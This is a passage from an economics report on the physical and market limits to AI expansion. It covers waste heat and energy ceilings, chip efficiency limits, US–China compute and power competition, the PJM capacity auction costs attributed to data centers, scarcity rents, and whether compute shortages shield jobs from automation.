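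The growth rate matters much more, and Nachtrieb and Smith's choice of 15% is questionable. It is the recent growth rate of data center electricity use, but they apply it to all the energy people use. If data center use alone grew at 15% from its 2025 level of 485 terawatt-hours, it would match the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 97 years, not 58. They suggest that collecting solar energy in space is the obvious next step, and one of them works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit from that.

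Moving into space would only postpone the limit. If energy use grew 15% a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output after about 200 years. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that about 35 years later, people would have to reach new stars faster than light travels to sustain that growth.

Waste heat mainly limits the use of fuels, including nuclear ones. Fusion reactors could run on deuterium, a form of hydrogen found in seawater. The oceans contain enough of it to supply 3% growth for about 680 years, but the waste heat would boil them in half that time. Solar panels add less heat because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, although dark panels absorb more than desert sand does. A solar economy would therefore run out of land before it overheated the planet.

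The physicist Tom Murphy popularized this kind of calculation in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), starting from the 2.9% annual growth in US energy use since 1650. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), he uses 2.3%, a tenfold rise each century, and finds that Earth's surface would boil in just over 400 years. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) extends the argument to other Earth-like planets and finds that growth of about 1% a year would make them uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years.

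Murphy presents his figures as proof that such growth must stop, not as a prediction that anyone will boil the oceans. He also says that present climate change traps about ten times as much heat as people release directly. The gap is wider than that, because he spreads waste heat over Earth's cross-section, which is a quarter of its surface area. Over the whole surface, waste heat is about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with around 1 watt from climate change. Waste heat is a problem for later centuries at normal growth rates, but at Binder's rates it would become one within about 15 years of full automation.

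### Landauer's limit

More efficient computers could let AI grow after its energy supply stopped growing. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

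The server in Binder's calculation uses about 4 × 10^−13 joules per operation, 140 million times the minimum needed to erase one bit. But each operation erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, efficiency could still improve about 140,000-fold, which would take 35 years at the recent pace of 40% a year.

Ordinary chips will probably hit a limit sooner. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that conventional silicon chips could become about 200 times more efficient before the energy lost in transistors and wiring stopped further progress. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, that would take 16 years. Computers that never erase information could in theory go below Landauer's limit, but they would have to run slowly, and nobody has built a useful one.

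Even so, computing has a lot of room to grow. Computers that erase 1,000 bits per operation and run at Landauer's limit on 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs could perform about 4 × 10^32 operations a second, 400 billion times Restrepo's estimate of the world's present capacity. If the world's computing power tripled every year, as AI's did in 2025, it would reach that level in 24 years.

Physical work has far less room for efficiency gains than computing does. Chips could become hundreds or thousands of times more efficient, but a smelter that already uses no more than twice the energy its chemistry requires can at best halve its energy use per tonne. An economy with a fixed energy supply could therefore keep adding AI researchers and designers long after its steel output had stopped growing.

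### Growth without more energy

Whether such an economy would keep growing depends on how much people value things that take little energy to make. World output has grown by about 3% a year, and Murphy attributes 2 percentage points to rising energy use and 1 to using less energy per dollar of output. He doubts that energy use per dollar can keep falling for long, because electric motors are already 80 to 90% efficient and LED lights are within a factor of three of their theoretical limit.

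Services such as counseling or art need little energy, so they could in principle keep growing after physical production stops growing. Murphy considers an economy in which physical goods start at half of output and stay flat, while total output rises by 2.3% a year. Physical goods would be 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two. Food, energy and materials would then be almost free, even though their supply was fixed and everyone needed them. Murphy finds this absurd, because one rich person could buy them all and raise the price. If services could never exceed 75% of the economy, total output could only double before growth stopped.

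Farming is a partial counterexample to Murphy's argument. Nobody can live without food, yet farming has shrunk to less than 1% of US output, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes. The counterexample is only partial because farmers kept producing more, while Murphy's argument concerns goods whose supply can't grow.

In economic terms, his intuition is that the elasticity of substitution between energy and everything else is below one. If energy stayed at today's level in the earlier worked example, output could rise at most 20-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 260-fold at Stern and Kander's estimate of 0.65. Reaching those ceilings would take at least 100 and 190 years at 3% growth, but about 11 and 21 years at 30% growth. Unless energy supply grew too, a limit that economists can safely ignore at ordinary growth rates could therefore end an AI boom within a generation.

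Furse (2025), in *Are there biophysical limits to technical change?*, reviews research that, like Ayres and Warr's, traces how economies turn energy into useful work and finds that economies depend on physical laws. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, are more optimistic. They combine simple models of the economy and the climate to estimate when waste heat would stop growth. Depending on which plausible values they use, this happens within a few hundred years or never. They also use historical data to show that people have replaced scarce resources with more plentiful ones.

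Their optimism applies to slow growth. They find that past improvements in productivity could support combined economic and population growth of 1.2% a year, which would double output about every 58 years. An economy that doubled every two years would have to make the same substitutions about 30 times as fast.

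## Who gains and who pays when power and materials are scarce

Until buyers find a substitute for a scarce input, its owners can charge more for it. Economists call the extra income a scarcity rent. The owners would supply the same amount for less, and receive more only because buyers are competing for the input.

Suppose ten companies each want one megawatt of power, and the most they would pay ranges from $60 to $150 per megawatt-hour in steps of $10. A plant can supply six megawatts at a cost of $50 per megawatt-hour. The price settles between $90 and $100, and the six companies willing to pay the most buy all the power. At $95, the plant's owner earns a rent of $45 on every megawatt-hour. This rent only moves money from the buyers to the owner, but the economy loses the work the other four companies would have done.

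### Countries with power and countries with chips

China has plenty of electricity and too few advanced chips, while Europe can buy the chips but is slow to power them.

| | Power capacity added in 2025 | Power price for heavy industry (US = 1) | Access to the best US chips | Share of world AI compute, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 50 GW | 1 | Unrestricted | About 75% |
| China | About 540 GW | About 1.3 | Blocked by export controls | About 15% |
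| European Union | About 80 GW, mostly solar | About 2 | Mostly unrestricted | Under 5% |
| Gulf states | No comparable total | Low, often set by the state | US license needed | Small so far |

The capacity figures come from government agencies and European trade groups, and the prices from an IEA comparison for 2024. Much of China's new capacity is solar, which averages far less than its maximum output over a year, so electricity use is a fairer measure. China's electricity use rose by about 500 TWh in 2025, slightly more than all the world's data centers used.

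Some Chinese provinces make power cheap for AI, although Chinese power is not especially cheap on average. *China's AI compute centers*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer electricity subsidies of up to 50% to large sites that use domestic chips. A 50% subsidy would bring the average Chinese price down to about two-thirds of the American average.

For companies that can buy any chip, speed matters more than the price of power when choosing a country, as it does when choosing a site. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. In the United States, where that value is roughly $10 billion, a one-year delay would reduce it by about $550 million. Doubling the electricity price for the site's whole life would reduce it by $441 million. A typical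 project takes 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. At the American cost of delay, Germany's extra 18 months compared with the United States would cost about $825 million, nearly twice the loss from doubling the electricity price.

The model relies on public data about a secretive industry, so its ranking of countries is more useful than its dollar amounts. It leaves out the war with Iran, which the paper treats separately. The Gulf has an advantage in speed, but the war could outweigh it. A six-month delay and somewhat higher building and insurance costs would push returns in the Emirates 1.7% below those in the United States, and a longer war would leave them 7.8% below.

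### Huawei's Horinger site

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's power construction could help it catch up with the US. A good test of this is the site that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, has in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are plentiful.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and used the heat these could remove to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They then estimated which chips Huawei had available when each building opened. From this, they estimated that the site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, with a combined computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about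 14 times that capacity, or about eight times if Horinger is at the top of the range.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power draw of the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A current NVIDIA chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s and draws 1.7 to 2.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. That is 0.7 to 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so Huawei's chips use two to three times as much power for the same computing. Even with the 50% subsidy, the electricity for a given calculation would cost from a third more to twice as much as in the United States.

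China has enough power to match Colossus 2 with Huawei's chips. Doing so would take about 2.4 GW, a tiny part of the capacity the country adds each year. But it would also take about 1.6 million of the newer chips, and Huawei had sold only 1.5 million of the newer and older types combined by the end of March 2026. Because the older chips are slower, all 1.5 million together would provide less computing power than this one American site.

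SemiAnalysis makes the best case for the power advantage. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips and delivers almost twice the computing of NVIDIA's 72-chip rack, even though each Ascend chip has a third of the performance of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip. So abundant power can make up for weak chips, with a larger electricity bill, but not for a lack of chips, because a system like this needs five times as many of them.

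A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is the main reason Huawei can't make more chips. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But NVIDIA's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow over the same period. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but think it unlikely to catch up. Epoch AI expects one more building at Horinger to start up in December 2026 and another in early 2028. Together they would bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents, still about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

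China is further behind in chips than in AI models. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China as dominant in raw materials and ahead in energy, and the G7 and its partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing. They rate the two sides as level in AI models. The chip shortage has forced Chinese developers to get more out of each chip, and they have also rented chips abroad.

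### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, cites a forecast that Chinese companies will rent foreign computing capacity equal to a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is close to the capacity of Colossus 2. Renting lets a Chinese company use another country's electricity and NVIDIA's chips without importing either.

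The US Commerce Department's export control bureau says a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions this way, through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide significant computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million points on a US scale of processing performance, or about 760 H100 chips at roughly 15,800 points each. Linked data centers count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting up the work.

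Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying US-based buyers there. It restores license requirements for an older list of countries that includes the Gulf states.

While memory and chip factories run near their limits, a rule like this mostly changes who gets the chips. If NVIDIA can't sell chips to a Malaysian company with Chinese tenants, it can sell them to another buyer. Chinese developers lose, as do the local companies that hoped to host them. American cloud companies gain because they can build in the same five countries with less paperwork. The rule may also strengthen Chinese demand for Huawei's chips, but Huawei can't raise its output much until its memory supply improves.

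### Poorer countries and mineral exporters

Copper exporters stand to gain the most from higher mineral prices. Chile mines about 5.3 million tonnes a year and the Democratic Republic of the Congo about 3.3 million. The copper price rose from an average of $9,500 a tonne in 2025 to about $13,500 in mid-2026. If that increase lasted, it would bring in an extra $21 billion a year in Chile (roughly 6% of GDP) and $13 billion in the Congo (roughly a sixth of GDP), although foreign companies own many of the mines and keep part of the money. Little of this gain comes from AI. Data centers and their power supply use about 4% of the world's copper, and accidents and the acid shortage had a larger effect on the 2026 price.

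Minor metals bring in far less. At $1,000 a kilogram, a year's gallium output would sell for $760 million, a trivial sum for China. Gallium's value to China is as leverage, and Beijing has used its mineral export controls for that purpose.

When a country exports ore, the profits from scarcity may also go mostly to the refiner. On Akimitsu's scale, where 10,000 means a single supplier, cobalt refining scores 6,241 and graphite processing 8,649, and China dominates both. The Congo mines most of the world's cobalt but refines very little, yet it claimed a larger share of the profits by restricting supply. In 2025 it suspended cobalt exports and then replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled. This works only while buyers can't switch to other materials, and battery makers have been moving to designs without cobalt.

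Poor countries without minerals mostly lose. They compete for fuel, phones and computers with richer buyers who can outbid them. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI could also erode their main advantage in trade, cheap labor. If machines can answer calls or process invoices more cheaply, countries that export this work will earn less from it.

### PJM's capacity bill

Electricity users on the same grid also compete with each other. PJM pays power plants for the electricity they produce and, separately, for promising to be available when demand peaks. It buys these promises at auction, and every winning plant receives the same price, set by the most expensive plant needed. Utilities pass the cost on to their customers.

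PJM's capacity auction for the year starting June 2024 cost $2.2 billion, and the next one cost $14.7 billion. PJM needed only slightly more capacity, but old plants had closed, and PJM had lowered the ratings of gas plants after many failed in a winter storm. With so little spare capacity, a small increase in demand raised the price sharply.

| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Part that the market monitor attributes to data centers |
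|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29 | $2.2 billion | Not estimated |
| 2025 | $270 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026 | $329 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027 | $333 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028 | $325 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The last column comes from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. The company compares each auction's cost with what it would have been without data centers. Over the four auctions, the difference is $29.4 billion, or 46% of their total cost, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

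Most of this money pays for data centers that don't exist yet. In the auction for 2027, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion was for unbuilt sites that might open in time (Utility Dive). Actual demand has grown much more slowly. PJM's peak on July 2, 2026 was a record 168.2 GW, but that was only about 3 GW above the record set almost two decades earlier (Fortune, 2026). If some of the forecast sites never open, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

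Data centers' falling share in the table is misleading, because a cap has held down prices in the last three auctions. Without the cap, the July 2026 price would have been $554.72, according to Techstrong IT. At that price the same capacity would have cost $28 billion, so the cap saved customers about $11.6 billion. It also reduced the cost that the monitor's method can attribute to data centers.

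Owners of existing plants collected nearly all of the increase. PJM (2026) reports that new plants and upgrades supplied only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts it bought in July and will receive about $62 million of the $16.4 billion, or 0.4%. Some of the rest keeps old plants open. After the July 2025 auction, Energy Central reported that the owners of 17 generating units had dropped plans to retire them, which kept about 1,100 megawatts on the grid. But most existing plants would have run anyway, so for them the higher price is close to pure scarcity rent. Not every customer pays the higher price, because some utilities own their plants or have long-term contracts. Despite the higher price, PJM is still 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability standard for 2028.

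Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM itself. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has some interest in clearing data centers of blame. But their explanation and the monitor's can both be true, because when supply is tight, removing either the data centers or the errors would lower the price sharply. Adding the two estimates together would therefore count some of the same dollars twice.

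### Why demand growth has also lowered prices

Ryan Wiser and colleagues at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared US states between 2019 and 2024 and found, in 2025, that growing demand had tended to lower electricity prices. An extra 10% of growth in electricity use was associated with an average price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. AI companies often cite this finding, which appears to directly contradict the PJM figures.

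The explanation is spare capacity. Suppose a grid spends $600 million a year on wires and plants, sells 10 TWh, and pays $40 per megawatt-hour for fuel. Its average price is $60 for fixed costs plus $40 for fuel, or $100 per megawatt-hour. If data centers add 10% to sales and the grid already has room for them, the fixed cost falls to about $54.50 per megawatt-hour and everyone's price drops to about $94.50. If the grid has no room, the new demand causes a shortage. If that shortage adds $15 to the price of every megawatt-hour, customers pay about $109.50, because the increase outweighs the savings from sharing fixed costs.

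The Berkeley study covers years when most states had spare capacity, and it ends before PJM's first expensive auction took effect in June 2025. Some of the correlation may also exist because companies that use a lot of power choose states where it is cheap. The finding applies well to places with idle power plants and wires, but poorly to PJM in 2026.

Data centers raise household bills noticeably, but by less than the auction totals suggest. In the first seven months of 2026, they added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price through capacity costs, according to the monitor's figures in Utility Dive (2026). A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $9 more a month if its utility passed on the full amount. The total wholesale price rose by $37, to $116.53, so these charges account for at most 28% of the increase. The monitor's figure excludes any effect data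 centers had on energy prices or transmission costs, so their true share could be higher.

### Making data centers pay

On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Joseph Bowring, who runs Monitoring Analytics, thinks they can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules because everyone in the auction pays the same price. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants. PJM would hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't.

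In August, PJM asked FERC to approve a one-time "backstop" auction for the missing capacity. PJM warned that the plan will succeed only if states protect their retail customers from the costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). The ordinary auctions continue. In November, PJM's market monitor and several states' consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone the December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

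States have more control over the cost of wires and utility-owned plants. Ohio regulators decided in 2025 that new data centers served by American Electric Power must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Virginia approved similar terms for Dominion Energy's largest new customers from 2027. These rules protect other customers if a developer overestimates its needs or goes bankrupt, and they discourage speculative requests. But they don't lower the capacity price, because a data center that pays its own bill still raises the auction price for everyone else. Only new supply, a separate auction, or data centers willing to switch off at peak demand can lower that price.

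### Who collects the rent

Memory makers have earned far more from the AI boom's shortages than power companies have. DRAM sales brought in nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the prices of a year earlier, the same sales would have brought in around $44 billion. The difference, about $155 billion, came from higher prices and a shift to more valuable products, and is more than nine times what PJM's capacity auction costs in a whole year.

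This also shows that a shortage can raise prices more than a monopoly does. Akimitsu finds that the AI supply chain gets more concentrated further from the customer. On an index where 10,000 means a single supplier, the use of leading models scores 1,150, cloud computing 1,410, and the machines that print the finest chip patterns 10,000. Memory scores only 4,174, yet its price rose the most. TSMC has hardly any competition for leading AI chips, but its gross margin rose by only 1.5 percentage points in the second quarter. A supplier that depends on the same few customers for decades may prefer not to charge as much as it could.

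Others collect smaller amounts:

- Owners of GPUs and of turbine delivery slots have also raised their prices, but by far less than memory makers did.
- Copper miners would earn about $92 billion more a year at $13,500 a tonne than at $9,500, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.
- Landowners gain if their site already has power. If it lets a 100-megawatt data center open a year sooner, it could be worth up to $550 million more to the buyer by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate, though competing sites keep the price below that.

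Utilities that own power lines gain by building more, whatever happens to the price of power, because regulators set their profits as a percentage of what they invest. Some workers also share in the profits from scarcity. SK Hynix agreed in 2025 to pay its employees 10% of its operating profit, which became a very large sum when memory prices soared.

Most of these rents should shrink as supply grows. Memory makers are using their profits to build factories, and the added supply will eventually erode those profits. Taxing them heavily now could prolong the shortage. Rents on things nobody can build more of could last much longer.

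### Korinek and Stiglitz on fixed resources

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz consider an economy where machines can do human work but production also needs something fixed, such as land. Companies keep adding machines as long as they are profitable. This increases the supply of labor but not of land, so land becomes the bottleneck and its owners take a growing share of income. Wages fall for people who compete with the machines, even as the economy grows.

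The production function from earlier in the report can illustrate this. Suppose the fixed resource starts with 5% of income, its elasticity of substitution with everything else is 0.5, and machines are perfect substitutes for workers.

| Total work by people and machines | Output | Share of income going to the fixed resource | Pay for an hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 1 | 5% | 1 |
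| 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 0.48 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% | 0.03 |

At an elasticity of one, the fixed resource would keep its 5% share, and pay would fall only to 0.89 and then 0.79. So both the fall in pay and the ceiling on growth depend on this elasticity, which is uncertain. The example leaves out better technology, which would raise pay, and treats all work as equally easy to automate.

History is somewhat reassuring. Landowners took a large share of national income in farming societies and take a much smaller one in industrial societies, because people learned to get more from each field and to spend their money on other things. But that took two centuries, and an economy that multiplied its machine labor tenfold in a decade might not adapt in time. Sunlight and land are plentiful enough that the first fixed resource to limit growth might be something more local, such as permitted sites close to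 cities.

Governments can tax a permanent rent without reducing supply, since the amount of land stays the same whatever its owner earns. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a government could use such a tax to compensate workers without discouraging production. Whether a government would do this is a political question, and doing it is harder when foreigners own the land or minerals that the country's people depend on.

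### Whether scarce compute protects jobs

A company automates a task if the compute costs less than the worker. Chip shortages raise the price of compute, which should save some jobs, but at today's prices they give workers little protection. At $15,000 a year, an H100 chip rents for about $1.70 an hour. If one chip could replace an employee who costs $30 an hour, the rent would have to rise about 17-fold before the employee was cheaper. Even the price of standard memory chips rose only five- to sixfold in the 2026 shortage.

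The number of chips could still limit how many jobs are automated. By Binder's figures, replacing all the world's workers would take 320 GW of servers, so the 30 GW of chips sold by the end of 2025 could do the work of about 330 million people. At Restrepo's highest estimate of the brain's computing power, the same chips could replace only about 330,000. If software could already do every job, companies would bid up chip rents until renting enough chips to replace one more worker cost as much as that worker's wage. Most jobs would survive for a time, and the savings from automating the others would go to chip owners rather than to employers or customers.

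Under rationing, each chip goes to the task where it saves the most money per hour of use:

saving per GPU-hour = hourly cost of the worker ÷ GPU-hours needed to replace one hour of work

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the ranking works.

| Task | Worker's cost per hour | GPU-hours per hour of work | Saving per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | $20 | 0.5 | $40 |
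| Programming | $80 | 4 | $20 |
| Legal research | $100 | 10 | $10 |
| Warehouse picking | $20 | 5 | $4 |

If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, companies automate all four tasks. At $15 they automate only support and programming, and at $30 only support. The best-paid work may not be automated first, because it may also need the most compute. Physical work tends to be automated last, since it also needs a robot and may take far more computing per hour of labor.

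In practice, programming has been among the first kinds of work to be automated, because it pays well and needs no robot. AI companies also use automated programming to improve their own products, so they will pay more for chips than most employers can. This may delay some automation of ordinary office work.

Scarce compute protects low-paid workers from being replaced by AI better than it protects well-paid workers doing equally difficult tasks. It also protects workers in poor countries longer, because a GPU costs about as much in Manila as in Chicago but a worker there costs much less. Workers in call centers that serve foreign customers are less protected than those in local shops, because the call centers' clients could run the software anywhere. The same scarcity also raises workers' electricity bills and makes phones more expensive.

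The protection also wears off quickly unless progress in chips and software slows too. At the rates in Genewein and colleagues' report, the cost of a given AI task falls by about three-quarters a year even if investment in hardware stops growing. If automating a task now costs 16 times as much as paying a person to do it, the two costs would be equal in two years, around when TSMC's new factories open.
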